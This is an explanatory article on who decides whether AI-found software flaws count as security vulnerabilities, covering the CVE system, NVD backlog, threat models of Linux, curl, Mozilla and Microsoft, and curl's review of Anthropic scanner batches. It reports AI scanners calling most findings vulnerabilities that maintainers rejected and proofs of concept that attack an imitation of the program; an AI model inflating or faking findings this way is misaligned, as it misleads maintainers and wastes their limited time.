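# Who decides whether an AI-found flaw counts as a security vulnerability

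## The decisions between finding a flaw and calling it a vulnerability

A bug is any defect in software, whether or not it affects security. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability (by reading secret data, making unauthorized changes or stopping a system from working), or that lets someone violate a security policy. AI systems now find many of both. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, date this change to April 2026, when Anthropic introduced its AI model Claude Mythos Preview, and write that AI has since found flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them.

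No single body decides whether a finding is a vulnerability or an ordinary bug. The decision may fall to the volunteer who maintains the code, the company that sells it, or an organization authorized to assign official vulnerability numbers. They follow different rules and have different incentives, so they can label the same flaw differently.

### One crash in two places

An imaginary program that makes thumbnails of photographs has a defect that crashes it when it opens a picture file whose stated size is wrong. If a user opens such a file on a laptop, the program closes and the user starts it again, which is annoying but gives nobody power over anyone else.

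If a photo-sharing site runs the same program on a server to process every picture that strangers upload, anyone can stop the thumbnails for all the site's users by uploading the malformed file. Someone who sends it once a second can keep the service down all day. The faulty code and the crash are the same, but the flaw is a vulnerability on the server because a stranger can use it to make the service unavailable to other people.

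The laptop verdict holds only if the file can do no more than crash the program. If the file could make the program run instructions hidden inside it, the flaw would be a vulnerability on a laptop too, because people open pictures that others send them. The program's author usually can't know where the program will run. Many projects therefore write a threat model, a statement of which attackers and situations they defend against and which they do not.

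GNU Binutils is a set of command-line tools for building and inspecting compiled programs. Its *Binutils Security Process* assumes that the tools' input is trustworthy. The maintainers therefore treat a bug that depends on a crafted file as a security bug only if the person reporting it shows that it breaches a trust boundary, for example by running code as another user. Clifton (2026), the maintainer who proposed this wording, gave as the reason in *RFC* that almost all the official vulnerability numbers for binutils in the last few years were for crashes on fuzzed input, meaning files that a testing program had garbled automatically to see what would break.

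Moroney (2026) entered one of those crashes in the bug tracker of Fedora, a version of Linux, as *CVE-2025-69644 binutils* on the evening of 6 March 2026. The crash already had an official vulnerability number, but less than two hours later the tracker entry had the status "CLOSED NOTABUG". Both labels are defensible. Someone who runs the tools on files from strangers has a real problem, but the maintainers say that person should run them in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that limits the damage.

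### The people and bodies involved

The finder may be a lone researcher, a security firm, the project's own developers, or an AI company testing a new model. Even when an AI system does the searching, a person or company runs it and is responsible for the report. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source projects such as Kubernetes, asks finders to have a person review each report before it is sent and take personal responsibility for its quality.

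The report goes to the software's vendor or, for an open-source project, to the maintainer, who looks after the project and decides which changes go in. An outside reviewer sometimes checks it first. For projects that get too many reports, CNCF advises using a bug bounty platform, a company that runs reward schemes for people who find flaws, to do the first review.

The next decision belongs to the organizations that assign CVE numbers. The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) Program, a voluntary international effort, catalogues publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. It leaves most of the work to CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organizations allowed to assign numbers within a stated scope, such as one company's products. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), CNAs include software companies, open-source foundations, researchers, national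 response teams and bug bounty providers. The organization that makes a faulty product therefore often numbers its flaws too. The CVE Program calls whoever makes or maintains a product its "supplier", whether that is a company or a volunteer project. A finder can also be a CNA.

A body called a Root oversees each group of CNAs. A CNA of last resort can assign a number when the CNA with the best claim does not. The US organization MITRE currently fills that role and acts as the program's secretariat. A CVE Board approves the rules and can take away a CNA's status.

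Once a flaw has a CVE, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists it in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). NIST staff used to aim to add a severity score and a list of affected products to every entry, but the agency dropped that goal on 15 April (NIST, 2026). Staff had processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but submissions still arrived faster than they could process them. NIST now adds details promptly only to entries that meet its priority criteria and marks the others "lowest priority". *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reported that by August NIST was asking the public how to modernize the database for AI-powered vulnerability research.

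Downstream users come last. They are the companies, agencies and other projects that run the software or build on it. Few read vulnerability records by hand. They run scanners that compare their installed software with the published records and raise an alert when something matches, so they are unlikely to learn of a flaw that has no record.

### Identifiers and severity ratings

A CVE ID, such as CVE-2025-69644, is a public number for one vulnerability. Vendors, newspapers and scanners can use it to identify the same flaw. The CVE record is the entry that describes the vulnerability. People say "a CVE" for either the ID or the record, and the CVE Program's *Terminology* marks the bare abbreviation as ambiguous. No rule ties the year in the ID to the year of disclosure (Jericho, 2026, *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean*).

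A GitHub Security Advisory (GHSA) is a notice with its own identifier on GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects. In the usual process described in GitHub's *Repository security advisories*, the maintainer drafts the advisory in private, works on the fix in a private copy of the code, and publishes the advisory once users can install the fix. A CVE ID is optional. The maintainer can request one from GitHub, which is a CNA and usually reviews requests within 72 hours, but GitHub cannot assign one if another CNA covers the project.

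A severity rating measures how bad a vulnerability is. Most ratings come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a formula that gives a score from 0 to 10 based on factors such as how complicated the attack is and what privileges the attacker needs beforehand. *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a data explorer from the research institute Epoch AI, classes scores up to 3.9 as low, from 4.0 as medium, from 7.0 as high and from 9.0 as critical.

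A maintainer can fix a flaw without any of these, by changing the faulty lines and releasing a new version. The binutils maintainers write that they will give bugs outside their security policy less priority, but will not ignore them. The lack of a CVE ID also doesn't show that a flaw was harmless. Jericho reports that VulnDB, a separate vulnerability database, lists more than 116,000 vulnerabilities without one.

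### Six decisions, in order

In a tidy case, a finding passes through these decisions one after another.

1. Is it real? The finder answers first, and the maintainer or an outside reviewer checks. The usual evidence is a proof of concept, a piece of code that demonstrates the flaw. CNCF's contributors have seen proofs that do not compile. They also warn of a subtler failure, in which the AI writes an imitation of the program and then attacks the imitation. Checking a single report can take hours or days.

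2. Is it new? The maintainer normally decides, since the reports all arrive there. Two finders who run similar models over the same code may well report the same flaw, and CNCF has had duplicates even from a single reporter. A CNA has to ask again later, so as not to give one flaw two numbers.

3. Does it cross a security boundary? A security boundary is a line that the software promises to enforce, such as the one between an ordinary user and an administrator. The maintainer or vendor normally decides, with the threat model as the yardstick. In CNCF's example, a program already requires full administrator access to use, so a report that it can be made to take an administrator's actions has found no vulnerability. Here a real and new flaw either becomes a vulnerability or stays a bug.

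4. How severe is it? The maintainer, the vendor or the CNA gives a rating, and others may publish their own. NIST used to score every entry itself, even when the CNA had already done so. It stopped doing that routinely in April 2026, which leaves the CNA's own figure unchallenged more often than before.

5. Does it get an identifier? A CNA decides. The one with the most appropriate scope, often the supplier, has the first chance to assign a number.

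6. How is it counted? Whoever publishes a total decides: a database operator, a security firm, an AI company, a journalist. They choose whether to count bugs, fixes, advisories or CVE IDs, and over what period.

Real cases are less orderly. A maintainer may fix the flaw at once and settle the label later, or never. A CNA may assign a CVE number to something the maintainers consider harmless. It also matters how far a finding got through these decisions. A reviewer who confirms a crash has shown that the flaw is real, but may not have checked whether it crosses a security boundary. A company that then announces a number of "confirmed" findings could be counting bugs, vulnerabilities or a mixture.

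None of these decisions depends on whether AI found the flaw, because "AI-found" describes the finder rather than a type of flaw. A crash found by a model gets the same CVSS score as an identical crash that a student finds by accident. But AI has changed the workload. According to CNCF, people without expertise can now find real vulnerabilities with minimal effort, and can produce convincing but invalid reports just as easily. Most attention goes to scanning, while projects get stuck on sorting the results. Kubernetes, which has more elaborate procedures than most, was also starting to get stuck on writing and releasing fixes.

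### The number of published vulnerabilities in 2026

Publicly disclosed vulnerabilities for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for all of 2025. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by that afternoon. Another counter, CVE.ICU, showed 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Epoch AI's monthly figures add up to 109,348 by 5 December, compared with 47,801 for 2025.

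Most of the growth came in the second half of the year. Epoch AI shows 4,275 new records in January, 7,815 in June and 17,223 in November. Even in September, forecasters did not expect this increase. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*, cites a projection of 96,000 for the full year, made when the count stood at about 67,000. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August, where Epoch AI has 12,252 for August.

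These are counts of published records, which don't correspond exactly to flaws. Sources disagree on the total even for 2025, a complete year. The Stack, a technology news site, gives 48,185 and Jericho 48,175, while VulnDB tracked only 44,146 vulnerabilities for that year. Jericho concludes that at least 4,000 of the year's CVE IDs do not stand for distinct vulnerabilities. The gap is too small to cast doubt on the doubling, but it is a reason not to read much into the last few digits.

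It is harder to say how much of the rise is due to AI. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, whom Cornelißen quotes, thinks AI searches account for most of it. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), from APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, also cites CNAs clearing their backlogs, growth in GitHub advisories and the growing amount of software. Epoch AI adds that reporting practices vary a lot between organizations. After the Linux kernel project became a CNA in February 2024, it began assigning CVE IDs to thousands of bug fixes, which raised the totals for 2024 and 2025.

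### What the label sets off

Calling a flaw a vulnerability can set a deadline for patching it, because many organizations have tied their repair deadlines to the CVE record and its severity. Determinate Systems, which supplies software packages, promises its customers a fix for every CVE within 7 days if it is critical, 15 if high, 45 if medium and 90 if low, according to its *Determinate Secure Packages CVE Remediation Dashboard* (2026). In August 2026 the company was tracking 1,015 CVEs. On GitHub, a published advisory may trigger automatic alerts to projects that depend on the affected code. A bug fix without an advisory triggers no such alert, and people may take months to install it.

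In a June 2026 directive, which Cornelißen summarizes, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) moved federal agencies toward a finer rule. The deadline now depends on whether the affected system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. In the worst case, an agency has three days. The reasoning is that attackers exploit few of the flaws labelled as vulnerabilities. VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4%, and it has held steady while the total number of labelled flaws doubled.

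The label also brings credit. GitHub's advisories can name the people who contributed, and a CVE ID gives a finder something public to point to, which a line in a project's changelog hardly does.

Public claims about AI also draw on these labels. The Star's headline, *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026 as it did* (2026), attributes the whole increase to AI. But the article's figure of 45,207 flaws between January and 27 July counts every flaw the NVD recorded in that period, whoever found it.

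## Testing a flaw against the project's threat model

A maintainer or vendor can ask four questions to decide whether a real and new flaw crosses a security boundary. Some projects and companies have also published their own rules.

### Four questions to ask about a real bug

The maintainer can start by asking what the attacker already controls. The answer decided CNCF's example of the program that only administrators can use. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool and code library for transferring data over networks, apply the same reasoning to an attacker who tricks a user into running a strange curl command. That attacker could also have the user run a command that deletes every file on the computer.

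Whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability can depend on what an attacker would gain from it. *The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the documentation for the core of the Linux operating system, describes someone who builds a fully working fake keyboard to read seven leftover bytes of memory. The kernel's developers don't count this as a vulnerability, because the effort far outweighs anything the attacker could gain.

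The maintainer also has to ask whether the project ever promised to prevent the reported behavior. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which assigns CVE IDs for software in Erlang and related programming languages, treats a function that crashes on invalid input as a bug rather than a vulnerability, unless someone can cause the crash from across a trust boundary. It also rejects reports that depend on calling functions marked as internal, because the developers never offered those functions to outsiders.

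Last, the setup has to exist in real use. The foundation assigns a number only if the flaw is in released software and an attacker can realistically reach it. Some AI-generated reports fail this test. Curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* that the project gives the public tag "vuln:NONE" to reports that turn out to have no real security impact. Elsewhere on the same blog, Stenberg writes that many new reports come from AI models that combine options in ways nobody is likely to use.

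The crash in the thumbnail program on the photo-sharing site passes all four tests if the program's author offers it for use on strangers' pictures.

### What the Linux kernel guarantees

The kernel's developers wrote down their threat model in spring 2026 because of automated bug-hunting. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, explains that tools were finding bugs in random parts of the kernel and that people were submitting them as security reports. Most of the reports that reached the security team described ordinary bugs. Tarreau posted a first draft on 1 May, and Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, accepted the patches on 12 May.

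The developers give two main guarantees. The first is that an ordinary user can keep files, memory, running programs and communications private from other ordinary users. The second is that a user without special privileges cannot change the kernel's settings or memory, hand out privileges they do not have, or crash, hang or shut down the machine. A bug that breaks one of these guarantees is a security breach, while a bug that helps only someone who has already broken a guarantee is a "weakness".

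The list of exclusions is much longer. The developers do not count these as vulnerabilities:

- flaws in kernel versions that nobody maintains any more, in debugging or experimental features, or in unofficial versions of the kernel
- actions by users who already hold the necessary privileges, including anything done by root, the all-powerful administrator account
- attacks that work only in a laboratory, or that need so many attempts that an administrator would notice long before they succeeded
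- ways around the kernel's hardening measures that lead to no demonstrable attack
- leaks of small pieces of data that the attacker cannot choose, and leaks of kernel memory addresses
- misbehaviour caused by devices or disks that break their specification, including malicious file-system images
- attacks that need physical access, unless the administrator has set up technology meant to resist them
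- problems that proper permissions and limits would prevent

The last item is probably narrower than it looks, because it appears under the heading "Functional and performance regressions". The developers still want reports of all these problems and will fix them where they reasonably can, but as ordinary bugs.

Hardening measures make flaws harder to exploit without removing them. One such measure places the kernel's code and data at unpredictable memory addresses, so an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know which address to target. A bug that reveals an address defeats this protection but doesn't give the attacker control of anything. The developers therefore insist on fixing such leaks but refuse to call them vulnerabilities.

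That reasoning is sound for a leak on its own, but attackers can combine a leak with other flaws. In September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic reported a flaw in curl that could let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. Stenberg describes the leak of memory addresses as crucial to that attack because the server needed the addresses to build its payload.

The exclusion of malicious file-system images has caused more argument. An image is a file that holds the contents of a whole disk, and a user has to mount it (attach it to the system) before opening the files inside. The kernel lets only administrators mount images, so its developers hold administrators responsible for whatever gets mounted. In the May wording, Tarreau wrote that bugs triggered by crafted images were "generally" not security bugs. The current Linux kernel documentation omits "generally" and extends the rule to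 any device that breaks its specification, such as a USB stick that identifies itself as another kind of device. An exception remains for drivers that the developers have documented as hardened against hostile input.

In practice, people who are not administrators often mount disks. In 2025, the default settings in Ubuntu, Debian 12 and Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9, three popular versions of Linux, let anyone logged in at the desktop mount a disk image. That March, Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, published a CVE record for a memory error in the kernel's code for HFS+, an old Apple disk format. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-0927*, a crafted image could crash the system or possibly run an attacker's code. A published exploit used the flaw to give an ordinary Ubuntu user administrator rights.

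The kernel's own CVE team took over the record and rejected it on the grounds that only administrators can mount HFS+ disks. The team added that this "includes delegated mounting", where privileged software mounts the disk for somebody else. So the 2026 threat model is mostly a written version of a rule that the developers already applied. Separate rules determine which kernel fixes get a CVE ID in practice.

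One list also can't cover every part of the kernel. In the discussion of Tarreau's draft, the senior kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman noted that USB needs a different threat model from PCI, which connects devices such as graphics cards. *landlock*, a patch discussed in July 2026, proposes a separate model for Landlock, a kernel feature that lets a program restrict itself. In that model, the attacker is the restricted program, and a security bug is any flaw that lets it do something its policy should deny.

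### Crashes and documented behaviour in curl

curl's maintainers face a different attacker, the server at the other end of the connection. Under curl's policy, a malicious server that can make curl crash, "and nothing worse", has probably not found a vulnerability. The typical case is a null-pointer crash, in which a program tries to use memory address zero, which holds nothing, and the operating system stops it.

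The maintainers argue that a malicious server can already cause trouble without any bug, by stalling or by sending data very slowly or in enormous amounts. They also say that applications built on curl should be able to survive an ordinary crash. They leave some room for "special circumstances" but don't list any.

Similarly, they don't consider a busy-loop, in which a program uses all of a processor's time and gets nothing done, a security problem if it eventually ends. *This busy-loop is not a security issue*, a post on Stenberg's blog, discusses a March 2022 report about a server that closed a connection in the middle of a message. curl kept treating the connection as live and looped until it reached the application's time limit.

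In June 2026, however, the project published an advisory for a server-triggered loop. curl's *QUIC zero-length UDP datagrams busy-loop* (2026) describes a server that stalls the client indefinitely by sending a continuous stream of empty packets. Both flaws let a malicious server waste the client's processor time. The obvious difference is that the application's time limit ended the first loop.

The maintainers guarantee security only for programs that use curl's functions as documented. A flaw that appears only when a programmer does something the documentation does not support, or warns against, probably won't count as a vulnerability. In Stenberg's words, "If the problem is documented, then it likely isn't a vulnerability." The policy allows for disagreement about what the documentation means, and the maintainers accept that discussing it may persuade them that the flaw is a vulnerability.

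This gives a project some power over which flaws count as vulnerabilities. If a maintainer adds a warning about a behaviour to the manual, the next report of it is easier to dismiss. The warning is usually an improvement because it tells programmers what to avoid, but it does less for people who wrote their programs before it appeared.

### How Mozilla rates memory errors

A browser runs code from every site that its user visits, so Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has reason to be stricter about memory errors. It sorts vulnerabilities into four classes:

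- **sec-critical**: urgent flaws, for example ones that attackers already exploit
- **sec-high**: flaws that could compromise many users who do no more than browse normally
- **sec-moderate**: flaws that would be sec-high but need unusual or complex steps from the user, or have a limited scope
- **sec-low**: flaws with clear security implications that are very limited or that attackers typically can't exploit

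Most memory errors go straight into sec-high. An example is a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. If an attacker fills that memory with their own data before the program uses it again, the program may act on that data.

According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, published in May 2026, its engineers generally judge whether a flaw is exploitable from the symptoms of the crash, without building an exploit. They run Firefox with AddressSanitizer, a testing tool that detects when a program touches memory it shouldn't. If the tool reports a use-after-free or an out-of-bounds access, they assume somebody could exploit the flaw with enough effort.

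Mozilla gives two reasons. Someone analysing a dangerous flaw may wrongly conclude that it is harmless, so it gets too low a rating. The analysis also takes time that the engineers would rather spend finding and fixing more flaws. The second reason matters a lot when an AI system supplies hundreds of crashes.

Mozilla acknowledges that a "sec-high" rating doesn't mean anyone has shown a working attack. It adds that in most cases even a real exploit for one such flaw would not be enough to take over Firefox, because the browser runs web pages in a sandbox and an attacker would need a second flaw to escape it.

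Mozilla also rates that second flaw sec-high. When its AI system looks for ways out of the sandbox, the model is allowed to change the code inside it, to imitate an attacker who has already broken in. The kernel's developers would call a bug a weakness if it were useful only after an earlier break-in. Mozilla treats the sandbox as a separate boundary that should hold even when the process inside is compromised.

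The symptoms can also lower a rating. A memory error that occurs only when the computer runs out of memory is at most sec-moderate, unless someone shows how to trigger it precisely. A safe crash of the process that displays a page, such as a null-pointer crash, is not a security issue. A safe crash that forces the user to restart the whole browser is usually sec-low. Mozilla does not treat a crash near address zero as safe if the web page controls the distance from zero, presumably because the page could then direct the program to memory that is in use.

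### Microsoft's criteria for Windows

Microsoft publishes criteria for deciding a slightly different question, whether a flaw in Windows gets a security update. If the flaw violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough, the company intends to release an update or guidance. Otherwise, by default, it will only consider a fix for a future version. The criteria do not state how severe a flaw must be.

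Microsoft names ten security boundaries, including those between one user and another, between ordinary programs and the kernel, and between a virtual machine and its neighbours. Anything it leaves out is not a boundary by default. It also lists some things that people often mistake for boundaries. For example, an administrator who breaks into the ordinary Windows kernel has not crossed a boundary, because administrators can already switch off security features and uninstall updates. The Linux developers agree with Microsoft on this point.

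They also partly agree about hardening. By default, Microsoft does not issue updates for bypasses of randomized memory addresses or of User Account Control, the prompt that asks for permission before a program changes the system. It reasons that an attacker would also have to exploit another flaw or deceive the user for the bypass to be useful.

Microsoft lists its severity ratings in a second document. It rates a picture that crashes a photo viewer as low and a Word document that crashes the whole computer as moderate. It gives an "important" rating to all local flaws in which a program tries to write to memory it isn't allowed to write to, which is a rating by symptom, much like Mozilla's. It also gives an "important" rating to some leaks that help an attacker predict memory addresses, for instance when a web server learns them from a visitor's browser. Microsoft thus treats a weakness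 in the randomization itself differently from some leaks that help defeat it.

### Four hard cases

The table applies each organization's published rules to four flaws. "No rule" marks a case that the rules do not address directly.

| Flaw | Linux kernel documentation | curl | Mozilla | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash from a crafted disk image | Ordinary bug, unless the driver's documentation describes it as hardened against hostile input | No rule; curl does not mount disks | No rule; Firefox does not mount disks | No rule for images as such. A system crash is moderate, but a crash that needs a plugged-in device may rate "none" |
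| Null-pointer crash caused by a server | No rule for remote servers; the guarantee against crashes concerns users without special privileges | Usually an ordinary bug | Ordinary bug if only the page's process crashes; usually sec-low if the browser needs a restart | Low if a program needs a restart; moderate if the whole system crashes |
| Use-after-free with no known exploit | No rule on exploits; a vulnerability if an ordinary user can crash the machine with it | No rule; severity depends on how hard the flaw is to exploit | Normally sec-high | Important if the program tries to write to forbidden memory; otherwise it depends on the details |
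| Documentation that does not match behaviour | No rule | No rule for mismatches; the maintainers guarantee security for documented use | No rule | Moderate if Microsoft led customers to rely on the protection |

Use-after-free flaws show most clearly how much the choice of rule matters. If an AI system finds one in Firefox and demonstrates only a crash, Mozilla rates it sec-high, whereas curl's maintainers would treat the same evidence as the start of a discussion. The use-after-free that Anthropic's researcher reported to curl in September came with a reproducible attack. The maintainers rated it high rather than critical because an attacker would have to get many details right and would most likely cause only a crash.

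SearchSecurity's *Windows NTFS flaw posted after disclosure gets nowhere* (2018) describes a disk image that could crash Windows 7 and Windows 10 within seconds, made by Marius Tivadar of the security firm Bitdefender. Microsoft declined to assign a CVE ID or issue a patch, saying the attack needed physical access or a deceived user.

By 2025 Microsoft was assigning CVE IDs to flaws that attackers reach through crafted virtual disks. PT SWARM's *Buried in the Log. Exploiting a 20 years old NTFS Vulnerability* describes one that corrupts memory and can give an attacker higher privileges. By then, attackers had used virtual disks in several real attacks. Tivadar's image only crashed the machine, so Microsoft may have applied one consistent standard to both flaws. But a virtual disk can arrive by email, which makes "physical access" a weaker reason to dismiss an image than it once was.

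Mismatches between documentation and code get the least attention, although AI scanners report them constantly because a model can easily compare a sentence in the manual with the code. Whether a mismatch matters for security depends on the documented behavior. If a function is documented to return an empty result after an error but stops the program instead, that is normally a bug rather than a vulnerability. If a function is documented as making text safe to display on a web page but doesn't, programmers who relied on the manual have left their sites open to attack. Of the four organizations, only Microsoft has a written rule for this distinction.

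### Should projects draw their own line?

The argument for using the project's threat model is that maintainers know what their software is for. An outsider who sees curl hang may call it a denial of service, but curl's maintainers know that transfers stall for innocent reasons every day and that any serious application already has a time limit. Calling the hang a vulnerability would make thousands of organizations rush out an update that protects nobody. Stenberg makes this argument about the odd combinations of options that AI models find, saying that a CVE for them creates work for "a whole world that has to act on them".

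Treating a flaw as an ordinary bug also lets developers discuss it in public. Tarreau argues that a small closed group is less likely to find the best fix, since it may overlook legitimate uses and can do less testing. Secrecy has little benefit for AI-found bugs anyway, because the kernel's security team has seen several researchers report the same one, often on the same day.

The case against using the project's threat model is that users may depend on a protection without knowing that the project disclaims it. Someone who plugs in a borrowed USB stick expects to see a list of files. They don't know that the kernel's developers consider the stick the administrator's responsibility, which on a home computer means the user's own.

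Developers on both sides of the disk-image dispute have made reasonable points. In *Unprivileged filesystem mounts*, a file-system developer argues that the kernel cannot detect every malicious change to a disk without cryptographic checks, and blames desktop software that mounts whatever a user plugs in. Desktop developers have answered that their security model depends on a kernel that can handle malformed disks. Warnings would not help much, because people plug in a USB stick to see what is on it. The dispute predates the surge in AI reports. *Unmaintained filesystems as a threat vector* (Corbet, 2023) reported that kernel developers and Linux distributors were considering, "again", how to reduce the risk from badly maintained file systems.

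The maintainers who decide what counts as a vulnerability also have to handle the resulting work. In a post about curl, whose key maintainers are close to their limit, Stenberg says he intends to "deny and decline more vulnerabilities harder". His stated reason is that these flaws do not hurt any users, which may well be true. But a difference between curl's vulnerability counts before and after such a change would partly reflect the maintainers' patience with reports.

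On balance, projects should decide for themselves which flaws count as vulnerabilities, because nobody else knows the intended uses of thousands of programs well enough to do it for them. But excluding a flaw is safe only if somebody else handles the risk. curl's maintainers leave stalled transfers to application programmers, who can set a time limit, and the kernel's developers leave malicious disks to distributors and administrators. In the HFS+ case, the distributor had allowed desktop users to mount the disks but considered the resulting flaw the kernel's responsibility, so for a while nobody's threat model covered the user. Anyone who reads "not a vulnerability" in a bug tracker should check who is supposed to handle the problem and whether they do.

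### Policy files that AI scanners read

Written exclusions used to help mainly the people who sort incoming reports, but AI-assisted scanners can now apply them too. In May 2026 a software developer ran a couple of these scanners over curl's code and noticed that they had applied the project's disclosure policy, labelling a class of findings as bugs worth fixing but not security issues under curl's rules.

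In one case, a scanner found that curl's command-line tool could run out of memory for its internal bookkeeping when processing a very long list of form fields. It confirmed this by writing a 150,000-line configuration file that crashed the tool. The scanner filed the finding as a quality bug because an attacker would have to control the user's configuration or command line, a scenario that curl's policy excludes. It did the same with a small memory leak.

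This works because AI scanners are designed like coding assistants, which look for instructions in a project's files as they work. The developer got fewer irrelevant results than from comparable scans of projects without a written policy. This is one person's experience, not a controlled test, but trying it takes a maintainer little effort.

A useful file starts with a contact address and a private way to report flaws. It then needs a short threat model. Three or four paragraphs are usually enough to explain who the attacker is, what they control, and what the project tries to protect. For example, the maintainers of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, trust the operating system and the developer's own code, but not data that arrives over the network.

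The list of exclusions is the most important part of the threat model. Each entry should name a type of finding, state that it does not qualify, and give the reason. "Denial of service is out of scope" is too vague to help a scanner or a person. "Never-ending transfers do not count, because applications already need protection against stalled connections" is more useful, because readers can apply the reason to similar cases that the author did not think of. A maintainer can also add a rule that a mismatch between the code and its documentation is a vulnerability only if the documentation promised a protection that someone relied on.

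Finding these files is still haphazard. The same developer collected about five hundred projects with some kind of threat-model file. The files had many different names and were sometimes several folders deep. A standard machine-readable format with fields for what is in and out of scope has existed for a couple of years, but the developer had not come across a scanner that used it.

A policy file cannot stop someone who pastes in an invented flaw without reading anything. A scanner that follows the file will also repeat any mistake in it. A scanner that applied the kernel's exclusions to the HFS+ flaw would have filed it as an ordinary bug, and someone at Canonical who looked only at the security findings would not have seen it. Whoever runs the scanner should keep findings demoted to ordinary bugs, and a distributor should sort them again under its own threat model.

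## Judging a batch of AI reports: curl, FFmpeg and Linux

Twice in 2026, curl's maintainers received a list of claimed vulnerabilities from an Anthropic system, judged every entry and published the totals. FFmpeg and Linux kernel developers instead argued over who should do the work that a report creates, and whether the report should stay secret in the meantime.

### Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl

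curl was a hard target for a new AI model. According to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, a post on Stenberg's blog, the project had already scanned its code with several AI tools. Their findings had led to between two and three hundred bug fixes in eight to ten months, and to perhaps a dozen or more CVEs.

Anthropic had offered some open-source projects access to Claude Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg signed a contract, but access was slow to arrive, and somebody who already had it ran the scan for curl instead. The report came on 6 May 2026 and covered 178,000 lines of code. Several copies of the model had read files in parallel, and the system had rechecked the source code before recording each finding. It had also used curl's list of past CVEs to search for similar mistakes elsewhere.

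The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", but only the system that produced them had checked them. curl's security team then spent some hours reviewing the five and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three others described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, so the team called them false positives. The last was "just a bug", curl's phrase for a defect whose security impact is too small to call it a vulnerability.

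The team therefore accepted one of the five findings (20%) as a vulnerability and two (40%) as real defects. With so few findings, changing one verdict would move either rate by 20 percentage points.

The report also described about twenty bugs that the system had classed as ordinary, and Stenberg saw barely any false positives among them. If all twenty are real, 22 of the 25 findings (88%) were real defects. Most of the mistakes were among the five findings the system had classed as vulnerabilities.

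Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos "was primarily marketing" because he had seen no evidence that it found more advanced problems than the earlier tools. It also led to fewer fixes in curl than they had. But Stenberg acknowledges that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find, so the totals can't show which tool is better.

### The batch of 45

At the end of October, the curl maintainer Max Dymond applied to enrol the project in OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans important open-source projects and sends them its findings. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, another post on Stenberg's blog, an automated email early on 5 November reported 45 security vulnerabilities, of which the scanner rated one medium and 44 low. The same delivery contained 23 findings that the scanner had classed as ordinary bugs.

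Every claimed vulnerability had its own report and a reproducer, which is code that triggers the problem. Many also had a suggested patch. Stenberg filed the 45 as separate public issues over several days so the team wouldn't get them all at once, and the maintainers reached an initial verdict on each. They had not yet analysed the 23 ordinary bugs when the post appeared.

| Maintainers' verdict | Mythos scan, May 2026 | OSS Scanner, November 2026 |
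|---|---|---|
| Claimed vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |
| Accepted as vulnerabilities | 1 | 5 |
| Just a bug | 1 | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 0 | 1 |
| Share accepted as vulnerabilities | 20% | 11.1% |
| Share that were real defects | 40% | 91.1% |

The last row adds the accepted vulnerabilities to the ordinary bugs, which gives 41 of 45 for November. In the one "completely wrong" finding, curl's code was correct, and the scanner's suggested change would have introduced the vulnerability it reported.

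The May scan has the higher share of accepted vulnerabilities, but the November scan has by far the higher share of real defects. Curl's maintainers confirmed 91% of the November findings but rejected 89% of the claimed vulnerabilities, so Anthropic could truthfully cite the first figure and a critic the second.

The disagreement in November was also smaller than the rejection rate suggests. The scanner had rated nearly everything low, and the maintainers put most of it one step below that. They agreed with four of the low ratings and lowered the single medium one to low. Stenberg said the reports were of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities".

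Both kinds of finding created work for the maintainers. The 41 real defects all needed attention, and eleven were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote the post. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. As far as Stenberg could tell, no user had ever run into these problems. If future batches are as trivial as this one, the project may reconsider taking part.

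### A higher bar for low severity

curl's maintainers had changed their standard shortly before they judged the November batch, which makes the 11.1% hard to compare with anything earlier.

*a CVE dispute* (2026), a June post on the same blog, explains the older practice. The team first decides whether a report describes a security problem, then grades the problem as low, medium, high or critical. It grades from "a pure curl point of view" because it doesn't know how people use the software. There was already a category below low, for "a rare few issues" in which the team could imagine a minuscule risk, but only after a convoluted series of steps.

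By November the maintainers had decided to gradually raise the requirements for a low rating. They now treat more of the issues that seem "too ridiculous or unlikely" as just bugs. In the November batch, 80% of the findings were just bugs, compared with an average of about 43% for vulnerability reports earlier in 2026.

At the earlier average, the maintainers would have classed about 19 of the 45 findings as just bugs, but they classed 36 that way. As a rough estimate, if the stricter standard caused the whole difference of 17, they would have accepted about 22 findings as vulnerabilities under the old standard, or 49%. If it caused none of the difference, they would have accepted the same five. Stenberg says the project has "shifted slightly", so the number under the old standard would probably have been nearer to five, but nobody has judged the batch that way.

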